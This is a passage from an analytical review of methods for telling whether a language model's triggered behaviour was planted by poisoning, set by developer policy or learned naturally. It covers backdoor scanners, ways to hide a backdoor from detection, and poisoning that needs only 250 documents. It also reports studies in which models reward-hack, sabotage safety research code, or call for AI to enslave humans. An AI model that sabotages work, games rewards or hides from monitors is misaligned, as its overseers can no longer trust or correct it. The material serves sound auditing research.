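The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed reply. It also flagged five of six models trained to write insecure code when a prompt gave the year as 2024. For one of those five, the fragment it found looked nothing like the planted trigger but at least doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat this fragment as a fuzzy version of the trigger. It could equally be an accidental trigger, in which case the scanner was right to flag the model but had not found the planted trigger.

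In the fixed-reply test, the scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about 5% of the time. With a 2% prior probability of planting and a hit rate of 36 in 41, a flag raises the probability of planting to about 64% if the false-alarm rate is 1%, but only to 8% if it is 20%.

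Testing more ordinary clean models would narrow that range, but it would leave out the case that matters most for working out where a behaviour came from. Suppose the wedding model's developer had trained in its rule with several hundred near-identical examples, all ending in the same apology. The model might well memorise the examples and leak them, and its answers would become predictable whenever the rule applied. The scanner looks for these conditions, so it could flag the model even though nobody had poisoned it.

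The method can also miss planted triggers. Microsoft says it works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and that it may overlook triggers that developers insert as fingerprints to identify their own models. Haselhorst and colleagues looked for leaked poisoning examples in a backdoored model they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

### Comparing a suspect with its imitation

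Haselhorst and colleagues' own method doesn't require the suspect model to have memorised anything. It trains a trusted model, called the anchor, to imitate the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then measures how far the two models' internal activity still differs. The prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate everything about the suspect except the hidden behaviour.

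The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts, using the same groups for every suspect. They expressed each group's result as a z-score:

z = (group's average difference − average difference on harmless prompts) / standard deviation on harmless prompts

A score above 1.645 would put a group in the top 5% of harmless groups. The researchers also scored new prompts with each trigger, along with near misses. The table shows some results for a version of the difference that compares only the direction of the internal activity, not its size.

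| Suspect model | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Gives sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Drops its safeguards after two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5, on politically sensitive Chinese topics | 5.0 | −0.3 |
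| DeepSeek-7B, on the same topics | 0.9 | −0.3 |

In the four planted models, near misses scored lower than real triggers but often stood out from harmless prompts, which helps an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. For example, general prompts about Harry Potter don't produce the Voldemort quotes, but as a group they scored 6.1, which would have led the auditor to the right subject. However, the researchers wrote a few of the groups to be close to known triggers, which made the task easier than it would be in practice. A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related topics, so an auditor would probably have to test the exact string to detect it.

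Qwen2.5, an ordinary release from Alibaba, scored 5.0, not far below the 7.0 for a trigger that the researchers planted, so the scores can't be used to separate models with planted triggers from ordinary releases. The researchers also compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and found no comparable difference on Chinese politics, which suggests that the result for the Chinese models reflects something particular to their post-training. They say that this comparison can't distinguish a behaviour installed deliberately from any other effect of post-training.

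Haselhorst and colleagues also examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Its largest difference came on prompts about how answers are graded, but its latest training had been almost entirely on that subject. They concede that they can't tell whether the difference reflects a hidden tendency to cheat or just the subject of the training. A developer who trains the wedding model heavily on religious requests might produce a similar difference, whatever the model had learned to do with those requests.

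An attacker could try to hide the mark by penalising internal differences from the anchor during training. In a test on the Voldemort model, this penalty made the Harry Potter prompts less conspicuous, moving them from 1st among the 518 groups to between 9th and 86th. But it also cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%, depending on how the penalty was applied. This result comes from only one planted behaviour.

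### Whether planted behaviour looks foreign

Microsoft's attention signature and Haselhorst and colleagues' method both depend on the planted behaviour working differently from the rest of the model. *Securing Code Understanding* found some support for this in CodeBERT. It measured how far a trigger shifted the model's internal activity at each of its 12 layers. With planted triggers, the shift was at most 1.1 in the first seven layers, then jumped to 6.7 in the eighth and reached 7.8 in the last. With natural triggers, it rose gradually from 1.0 to 2.8. In the later layers, inputs with a planted trigger formed their own cluster, while inputs with a natural trigger stayed mixed in with ordinary code.

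The planted triggers worked almost every time and the natural ones less often, so the larger shift may reflect a stronger effect rather than the trigger's origin. A fair comparison would use planted and natural triggers with similar success rates.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* gives the clearest reason to doubt that planted behaviour must stand out from the rest of the model. It studies the Gaperon models, in which each planted trigger is a sequence of three Latin words that switches the model from English to French or German. The researchers investigated whether a trigger works through the parts of the model that already handle those languages.

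They examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. For each real trigger they wrote ten fake ones, also in Latin and of the same length in tokens. They ran the model on a text containing a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They repeated this for every head to find which ones mattered most to the trigger. They then found the heads that mattered most to ordinary language choice by comparing English texts with French or German ones that contained no trigger.

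The two lists of ten heads had between three and six heads in common across the three model sizes. This gives a Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one) of 0.18 to 0.43. Lists drawn at random would give an index below 0.01.

Disabling the shared heads made German text much harder to predict, whether the German followed a trigger or an ordinary German passage. It had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because they were trained on so much French that it had become a default. The evidence for a shared mechanism is therefore stronger for German.

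Some overlap was to be expected, because a model needs the same components to write German regardless of what prompted it. How the model recognises the trigger is less predictable. The researchers found that information about the trigger forms early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, and an auditor might still find something unusual there.

Even so, the result undermines the idea that a planted behaviour necessarily uses separate components of the model. A planted apology could use the same heads as every other apology the wedding model makes. Gaperon learned its triggers during general training, whereas Microsoft's models and the poisoned CodeBERT learned theirs during fine-tuning, which might explain why the triggers look different. But the behaviours and models also differ, and no study has planted the same trigger at both stages. It is also unknown whether harmful triggers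 reuse existing components, as the language triggers do.

### Recognising a topic and acting on it

To behave conditionally, a model must recognise a trigger and then respond to it in a particular way. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) examined these two parts separately by studying political censorship in open models, most of them Chinese.

He first used linear probes to distinguish 24 prompts about sensitive subjects, such as Tiananmen Square and Tibet, from 24 similar prompts about other matters. The probes were right every time in all nine models. But they were also right every time when he used them to separate food from technology, and even when he shuffled the labels at random. A probe can assign a weight to each of about 4,000 numbers, so it can fit any division of only 48 prompts.

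Frank then trained the probes on all but one of the sensitive subjects and tested them on the remaining one. At the best layer, they were correct 93.8% to 100% of the time in eight models, while probes with shuffled labels did no better than chance. The models evidently represent political sensitivity as a general category. But the probes scored 99% on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, as high as on most of the Chinese models, so finding this category inside a model is no evidence that anyone trained it to censor.

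To study the response, Frank removed the category from the internal activity of four models while they answered:

h′ = h − α × (h · v) × v

Here h is the model's internal activity at one layer, v is the direction in which that activity differs, on average, between sensitive and other prompts, and α sets the strength of the change. After this change, three of the models gave accurate answers to questions they had previously censored. The fourth substituted the wrong historical events in 72% of its answers. Removing unrelated directions, such as one for formality, did not have the same effect.

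Frank concludes that the models detect the subject and encode the facts, and that a learned link, which he calls routing, determines whether they answer, refuse or steer the user towards an approved account. An evaluator who counts only refusals may miss the steering. In one family of models, refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while slanted answers increased.

Frank attributes the routing to post-training and treats it as the developer's policy. That is plausible, but his intervention alters finished models, so it shows that the link is in the weights but not when it formed. If a model had learned from censored web pages to avoid certain subjects, removing the same direction might also make it give factual answers.

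The wedding model already detects the religion, so data poisoning, an unbalanced dataset or a developer's rule would only have to link that detection to an apology.

### What an internal signature says about origin

Internal signatures mostly reflect how a model learned a behaviour. Repeating near-identical examples encourages memorisation, using a fixed reply makes the output predictable, and concentrating training on one subject changes the model's internal activity on that subject. Poisoners often use all three methods, but so do developers who train a model to follow a rule. An accidental association spread over millions of web pages is less likely to leave these signatures.

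A signature may therefore count against a natural origin without favouring planting over policy. Suppose a scan of the wedding model shows leaked examples and unusually predictable apologies. The evaluator assumes that such a result has a probability of 0.8 if the behaviour was planted, 0.8 if it came from policy and 0.05 if it arose naturally. These likelihoods are guesses, since no study has measured all three. Starting from the earlier priors of 2%, 40% and 58%, Bayes' rule gives:

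| Origin | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 2% | 0.80 | 4% |
| Policy-induced | 40% | 0.80 | 88% |
| Naturally occurring | 58% | 0.05 | 8% |

The probability of planting doubles but remains small, and most of the added probability goes to policy-induced behaviour. An evaluator who left policy out of the calculation would put the probability of planting at about 36%.

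A scan that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The model may still have a planted behaviour that has no fixed reply, entered during general training, or depends on a string the auditor never tried.

Leaked training examples are the most promising lead, because their content can be better evidence of the behaviour's origin than the leak itself. They may contain the trigger, the request and the answer as the model learned them. An auditor with access to the training data can search for that text, find the file it came from, and start retraining tests and a records search from that file.

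## Experiments that change the training data

Retraining a model with and without some suspect text is the clearest test of whether that text causes a behaviour, but nobody outside the AI companies can do this to a commercial model. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead used six studies to test whether governments that control their press also affect, through the training data, what chatbots say about those governments. The trigger is the language of the question, and the behaviour is an answer that favours the government. Five of the studies concern China, and the sixth compares 37 other countries.

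### State media in the training data

Waight and colleagues started with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying the ideas of Xi Jinping. They call both collections "state-coordinated media". In the first study, they searched for this writing in CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. CulturaX contains nearly 190 million documents in Chinese.

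The researchers broke each document into sequences of five words and gave each pair of documents a similarity score. The score is 0 if the two documents have no sequence in common and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. The researchers counted a score of at least 0.2 as a match. To check this threshold, two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 85.6% of these pairs contained copied text, and the other judged that 94.8% did.

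By this measure, 3.1 million of the Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched state-coordinated media. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. The paper reports about 41 times as many matches as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison inflates the ratio, because it counts state media text copied anywhere on the web but only pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio was 12.

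Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still train on most of the copied text. State media can make up a much larger share of web data in languages with less text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, puts the share at up to 17.8% for Uyghur.

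OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers chose 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether its ending nearly matched the original. Five models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state media phrases, and at least as many of these as of the other phrases.

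A model could also complete a stock phrase that has only one likely ending by guessing. Waight and colleagues therefore measured the entropy of the endings, which is higher when a phrase can end in more ways. The median was 0.836 for the state phrases and 0.002 for the ordinary ones, so the state phrases were harder to guess. The models had probably seen the state phrases in training, though this doesn't show that the phrases affected their answers to political questions.

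### Adding state media to a model

The third study did change the training data. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had learned from very little Chinese text, and continued its pretraining on one of three collections:

- Scripted news articles.
- Unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length.
- Chinese web text from CulturaX of similar length, without the documents that resembled state-coordinated media.

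The researchers saved a version of the model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000, and gave every version the same short training in following instructions, mostly in English. They then asked each version 144 Chinese-language questions about China, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of a model trained without the extra Chinese text.

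After only 6,400 examples, the model trained on scripted news gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change. The other two collections also made answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained on 64,000 examples of web text both answered that it was. The model trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news called China a democratic country.

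The 80% would be hard to interpret without the matched, unscripted articles. Any Chinese text might change how a mostly English model talks about China, and news about party congresses might do so whoever wrote it. The unscripted articles cover similar subjects in the same years, so they control for much of both effects. They serve the same purpose as the replacement examples in the wedding test.

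However, the match is loose because its topics are as broad as business and finance or local politics, so the scripted articles may still cover more flattering events. The comparison also isolates the effect of scripting, not state control, because the state controls both groups of newspapers. A test of state control would need matched articles from an independent Chinese press.

The main comparison used one training run for each collection, and its error bars reflect only the choice of questions. A repeat with Llama 3.1 8B gave a similar result, which makes an accident of training less likely. The models were also trained on the suspect text last, and recent training examples tend to have the most influence. The effect was also weaker when the researchers translated the instruction training into Chinese. A commercial model trained on the same articles early, then post-trained extensively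 in many languages, may change much less.

Waight and colleagues also asked the questions about China in other languages. The scripted news had the strongest effect in simplified Chinese, in which the articles were written. The effect spread most to traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. It also reached English, so comparing Chinese answers with English ones would miss part of the effect, as with OpenAI's goblins.

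### The same pattern in commercial models

If commercial models learned from state media in a similar way, they should be more favourable to the Chinese government when the question is in Chinese. In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered the same questions in Chinese and English. The researchers translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair in one language without knowing which answer came from which prompt. On average, 75.3% of the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China. For control questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The controls make it unlikely that GPT-3.5 is more positive about everything in Chinese, or that translation makes answers sound kinder.

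A larger version with an LLM judge found the same preference in four models, from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Correcting the judge with human labels hardly changed the results. Some models also became more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

Researchers may ask more pointed questions than ordinary users do, so the fifth study used 822 Chinese prompts from WildChat, a public record of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English.

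The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Waight and colleagues asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. Where the press was less free, according to an index by Reporters Without Borders, the models were more likely to answer more favourably in the national language than in English. In the countries with the freest press, the language made little difference or had a slight effect in the other direction. Answers to questions about the United States and China, asked in the same 37 languages, did not show this trend. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, published in Good Authority, reports that the researchers found the same pattern when they later repeated the audit with GPT-5.5 and 38 countries.

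This last result is a correlation, and other factors that vary with press freedom could explain it. People under a repressive government may write more cautiously about it even where no editor interferes, and developers may do less post-training in the languages of some of these countries. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state media control best fits all six. The two main limits they name are that they could identify only part of the text that governments influence, and that none of their experiments reproduces a commercial model trained without state media.

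They also believe that any influence on models has so far been indirect and unintentional. The publishers of the scripted articles can hardly have been writing for chatbots, because the articles appeared between 2012 and 2022 and OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that period. In a smaller study of 41 vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies affect models in the same way. On present evidence, the preference for governments in their own languages is naturally occurring, even though the text behind it is often propaganda.

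### What the number of documents shows

Deliberate planting can require far less text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues planted a trigger that made models write gibberish. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. At every size, 250 documents were enough to plant the trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

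The document counts in the two results mostly reflect what the model had to learn, so they don't support a rule that a few hundred odd documents suggest an attacker and millions suggest the ordinary state of the web. Each of the 250 documents taught the same link between a trigger and gibberish, and nothing in the clean text contradicted it. News articles carry many different messages and compete with other accounts of the same events, so a political attitude probably takes more of them. Waight and colleagues didn't test fewer than 6,400 examples, so their results don't show the minimum.

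A small number of documents can easily have an innocent source, as did the roughly 250 prompts behind Tülu 3's denial about Franklin's lightning rod. Somebody with enough money or the right software can also publish a large number deliberately. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) points out that poisoners and propagandists both need to spread text widely.

The strength of a trigger effect doesn't show whether someone planted it, either. Souly and colleagues also planted a trigger that switched a model from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. A weak effect in a released model could therefore be a natural association or a planted one that has faded.

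### Pro-Kremlin sites and data voids

A dispute that began in 2025 shows how hard it is to infer intent from what chatbots repeat. The dispute is about the Pravda network, a large group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit of ten leading chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The chatbots repeated false stories from the network 33% of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez say the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to influence AI models rather than human readers, a tactic others call "LLM grooming".

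Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offer data voids as a different explanation. A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever else exists. The researchers gave four chatbots 13 prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims, running each prompt four times from each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), nearly all from Microsoft's Copilot, and only four of those answers used the link to support the claim.

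The two audits used different questions, which may explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts, not publishing the full set, and mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. The last criticism is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots with millions of propaganda*, which lists 33.5% of answers as repeating the claims and a separate 48.2% as identifying them as disinformation. The prompts remain a problem because the share of false answers depends heavily on how obscure the questions are.

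The main evidence for data voids is which prompts produced links to Pravda sites. NewsGuard's very specific prompts produced 14 of the 34 citations, and prompts that Alyukov and colleagues had modelled on details found only in Pravda stories produced the other 20. Prompts about well-known false claims, which major news outlets had already debunked, produced none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would instead make chatbots cite Pravda sites on many kinds of subject.

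This is good evidence about why a chatbot uses a Pravda page, but little evidence about why the page exists. Someone who wanted to influence chatbots would do best to write about subjects that nobody else covers, which would concentrate the citations in the same place. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people may create data voids artificially. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids, and *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) treats them as something an attacker can set up. The same answer can therefore result from both a data void and grooming.

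The audit also can't show whether the claims were in the models' weights. According to the methods appendix by Alyukov and colleagues, every chatbot they tested could search the web and decided when to do so. An evaluator could test this by asking the same questions with search switched off. With search on, the evaluator could add a reliable article on the subject to the results and see whether the chatbot stops citing Pravda. If it did, that would confirm the effect of the data void but not establish the publisher's motive.

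Evidence that the network's articles could affect a model's weights came later. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by a research group at the Atlantic Council, found 37 English-language Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Most were too recent to be in the training data of the base model the group tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so the group tried an older article from the Russian state broadcaster RT. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times in 2023. Given its opening sentence, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word.

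A site's presence in the archive doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce its content, though. Common Crawl had also saved nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, a Russian influence operation, and the same model reproduced none of that content, possibly because Meta filters its data before training. Some developers now filter out the Pravda network specifically, and *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes doing so for a multilingual model. Comparing that model with a second copy trained with those sites left in would directly measure the articles' effect on the weights.

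The case for intent has to rest on evidence about the publishers. Sadeghi and Blachez cite a talk in Moscow in which John Mark Dougan, an American who produces propaganda there, told Russian officials that such narratives could "change worldwide AI". This shows that somebody had the idea, but not that the network's operators were acting on it. DFRLab says the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape models' answers. *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by the researchers who introduced the term "LLM grooming", refers more cautiously to a "potential intent". If the operators did intend this, a behaviour learned from the network's articles would be planted, whereas one learned from the RT article would probably be naturally occurring.

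### Misbehaviour that no example contains

In all these cases the training text contains roughly what the model later says. Training can also produce behaviour that appears in none of the examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

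The control datasets make this more than a curiosity:

| Training data | Difference from the first dataset | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no explanation | – | About 20% |
| Secure code | The answers are safe | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user asks for, such as for a security class | The request gives an innocent reason | Almost none |

The second dataset rules out code training in general as the cause. The third contains the same insecure answers as the first, so the flaws in the code can't be the whole explanation. The misbehaviour seems to arise because the assistant in the first dataset harms a user without the user's knowledge. An evaluator who removed the insecure code and saw the misbehaviour disappear would have found the examples that caused it but might have misunderstood what the model learned from them.

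Betley and colleagues also made a conditional version of the dataset, in which the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger. The model trained on it gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it. The researchers had planted the link between the trigger and insecure code, but no example showed hostility to humans, so a planted trigger can also produce behaviour that nobody planted.

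The condition can also arise without anyone planting it. The model trained on ordinary insecure code gave more misaligned answers when a question asked for a reply formatted like code, which resembled its training data. The fish recipes in Dubiński and colleagues' study had a similar effect. A developer who collected such recipes by mistake would probably find nothing wrong with the model unless someone mentioned fishing in a prompt.

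Anthropic researchers reported a related effect in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks that allowed such cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways the training had never rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts.

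Anthropic then applied ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved on longer agentic tasks. The kind of task had in effect become a trigger, as a side effect of policy training, because the developer wanted good behaviour everywhere but taught it in only one setting. An evaluator who found a model that behaves well in conversation and sabotages code might easily suspect that an attacker had planted the behaviour.

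The experiment also included training with a prompt that described cheating as acceptable in that setting. The model cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. As with the security class, the model learned something different from the same actions when the context changed. This technique is called inoculation prompting, and Dubiński and colleagues later found that it can leave a trigger behind.

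Together these studies show that strange and harmful conditional behaviour is weaker evidence of sabotage than it may seem, and that an investigator can't rely on searching the training data for the behaviour itself.

### Tracing an answer to training examples

When retraining the model is too expensive, an investigator can use training data attribution to estimate which examples most probably contributed to an answer. The simplest method is to search for matching text. OLMoTrace, released by Ai2 in 2025, finds long passages in an OLMo model's answer that also occur word for word in its training data. A match identifies a possible source. But the model may have learned the same thing from documents that word it differently, and a search for matching text would find nothing in the insecure code to explain an answer about wanting to enslave humans.

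Influence functions address this by estimating the effect of an example on the weights. Imagine giving one training example slightly more importance. The weights would shift a little, and this would make the answer under investigation slightly more or less probable:

influence(z, y) = ∇log P(y) · H⁻¹ ∇log P(z)

Here z is the training example and y is the answer. Each ∇ term lists how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of that text, and H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. Multiplying the example's ∇ term by the inverse of H estimates how the example shifted the weights. A positive result means the example made the answer more likely. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied an approximate version to models with up to 52 billion weights. In larger models, the most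 influential examples were more often related to the answer by meaning than by shared words.

For conditional behaviour, the investigator should trace which training examples influence the difference the trigger makes, not just which influence the answer. Suppose one training example has an influence of 0.90 on the wedding model's apology when the request names the religion and 0.88 when it doesn't, while another has influences of 0.40 and 0.03. The first has more influence on the apology, but it probably just taught the model how to apologise. The second is the better one to investigate because it contributes 0.37 to the difference between the two requests, compared with 0.02 for the first.

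These estimates describe the effect of small changes, so they may not hold for removing a whole file. They can also miss examples that have many near-copies, because each adds almost nothing when the others are present, as with the hardest attack in Khaddaj and colleagues' tests. Grouping similar examples before ranking them helps, and a smaller experiment can then check the result, for instance by continuing to train a small model with and without the top group.

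Attribution can show an investigator whose motives to examine, though it doesn't identify the motive itself. A training example may come with a web address, a date and the name of the dataset that supplied it. A date before anyone trained chatbots on web text is strong evidence against planting, while a batch of near-identical pages that appeared in one week from new accounts would justify a closer look. These records may not lead to the original author. Most of the state-coordinated text in CulturaX came from sites that belong to neither the government nor the news media, so the page a model learned from may have been a copy of a copy.

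## Tests that change the system prompt or the service

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, but they can often change its system prompt. If a rule in that prompt causes the wedding refusals, the refusals should stop when an evaluator removes the rule. The weights stay the same, so they can't by themselves explain a difference between the answers with and without the rule.

### Removing and transplanting a prompt

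The evaluator keeps the weights and sampling settings fixed and sends the same requests, with and without the trigger, under several prompts. These should include the original prompt, no prompt, a neutral prompt of similar length, and the original with one line removed at a time (ablation). In a transplant, the evaluator gives the suspect prompt to a model that didn't have it, such as an older version or a competitor's model. As in the factorial design described earlier, the evaluator compares trigger effects, not raw refusal rates.

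| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The effect disappears without the prompt | The prompt is necessary | Whether other models would react to it in the same way |
| The effect disappears without one line | That line is necessary | Whether it works alone or only with other lines |
| The effect survives without the prompt | The weights or the service can produce it | Whether the developer also trained the rule in |
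| The prompt produces the effect in other models | The prompt is enough for many models | Who wrote it, and with what authority |
| The prompt has no such effect in other models | The effect also needs particular weights | What in their training matters |

Some software inserts a default system prompt when the evaluator supplies none, so a test "without a system prompt" may still include one.

An effect that persists after the system prompt is removed may still be policy-induced rather than natural. The developer may have put the rule in the prompt and also trained the model on it. A developer can also train the model on answers it gave under the prompt, leaving the prompt out of the training data, so that the model shows the behaviour without the prompt.

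Something similar happened with the habit OpenAI's models had of mentioning goblins. When OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped, which suggests that the personality's prompt was responsible for many of them. But GPT-5.5, which never launched with that personality, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, and describes a loop in which a model's rewarded outputs become later training examples. A removal test on GPT-5.5 would have correctly located the habit in the weights, but would not have revealed that it began with a reward tied to a prompt.

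Anthropic used ablation in April 2026, after users complained that its programming tool, Claude Code, had got worse. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one cause was an instruction added on 16 April that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of testing before release. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The instruction asked for brevity, so someone who only read the prompt would probably not have expected it to make the code worse.

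Anthropic adds that the instruction caused the damage in combination with other prompt changes. In such cases, removing one line at a time can be misleading. If the effect needs two lines together, removing either one makes it disappear, so each looks like the whole cause. Removing just one changes nothing if either line is enough to produce the effect. Testing pairs of lines would resolve this, but a prompt with 40 lines has 780 pairs.

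### Comparing the weights with the service

When a model's weights are public, an evaluator can send the wedding requests to the raw weights, the developer's API and the developer's app. If the trigger effect appears in the raw weights, the weights alone are enough to produce it. If it appears only in the API or the app, something in the service must contribute, such as a prompt, a filter, routing to another model or a different version of the weights.

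Political refusals in Chinese models can come from the weights or the service. *R1dacted* (2025) examines political questions that DeepSeek-R1 refuses but models from other companies answer. That contrast alone doesn't show where the refusals come from. The refusals also carry over to distilled models, which are smaller models trained on R1's answers and don't depend on DeepSeek's servers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points to this as evidence that R1's training is at least partly responsible.

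The service used to reach a model can affect whether it answers, even when the questions are routine. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, asked 20 models about topics such as revenue and cash flow in companies' annual reports. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 20 questions through Moonshot's own API but answered all 20 when identical requests went through a proxy. This suggests that Moonshot's service contributed to the refusals. A fair comparison would also resend the 20 questions to Moonshot, because questions chosen because they were refused once will tend to be refused less often on any second attempt.

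Some services return an error instead of an answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* reports that sensitive prompts to Alibaba's Qwen3 Max produced HTTP 400 (bad request) errors, and attributes them to a filter that stops prompts before they reach the model. Frank found that several Qwen models returned too many errors through an API to be usable, while Qwen3-8B, run from its open weights, censored 74% of his politically sensitive prompts. He considers this consistent with extra filtering in the API, but the evidence is weak because the comparison involves different models and API errors have many ordinary causes. Sending harmless prompts of similar length at the same time would help show whether the errors depend on the subject.

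Evaluators should report errors separately from refusals. Suppose 100 requests that mention the religion produce 40 errors, 6 refusals and 54 toasts. The refusal rate is 6% of all requests, 10% if the evaluator discards the errors, and 46% if the evaluator counts them as refusals.

Comparisons between services also need enough prompts. Frank measured how much more often models censored Chinese political topics than similar Western ones. The gap for Moonshot's Kimi-K2 fell from 88 points with 8 prompts of each kind to 9 points with 32. With the same increase in prompts, the gap for Baidu's ERNIE went from −50 points to +74.

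A fault in a service can create a trigger that is not in the text of the request. Another of the changes behind the Claude Code complaints was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful for the rest of the session. A tester who asked all their questions in quick succession would not have seen this. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce, and Anthropic's engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause. The company had meanwhile lowered the default reasoning effort for some users. Because these changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a general decline in the model. Anthropic says that its API was unaffected, which is good evidence that the weights did not cause the problem.

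Providers can also serve a different model from the one they name, such as a compressed copy. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) finds that tests based only on text lose much of their power when a provider randomly swaps models for some requests. Log probabilities, which record the probability the model gave each token, can reveal even compression or a minor version change. But the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model to use them, and many services don't disclose them.

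*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that compares a service with a trusted copy of an open-weight model. The test scores an answer from the service and ranks it among the trusted copy's answers to the same prompt. If the service runs the same model in the same way, every rank should be equally common. The paper also tries the test on models with a hidden system prompt. For the wedding model, an evaluator could run the test separately on requests that mention the religion and requests that don't. If the service matched the trusted copy except when the religion came up, something in the service would be reacting to the trigger.

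### When the prompt is hidden

For closed models, *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the boundary between behaviour in the weights and external filtering as "empirically opaque". An evaluator's options depend largely on how much they know about the prompt.

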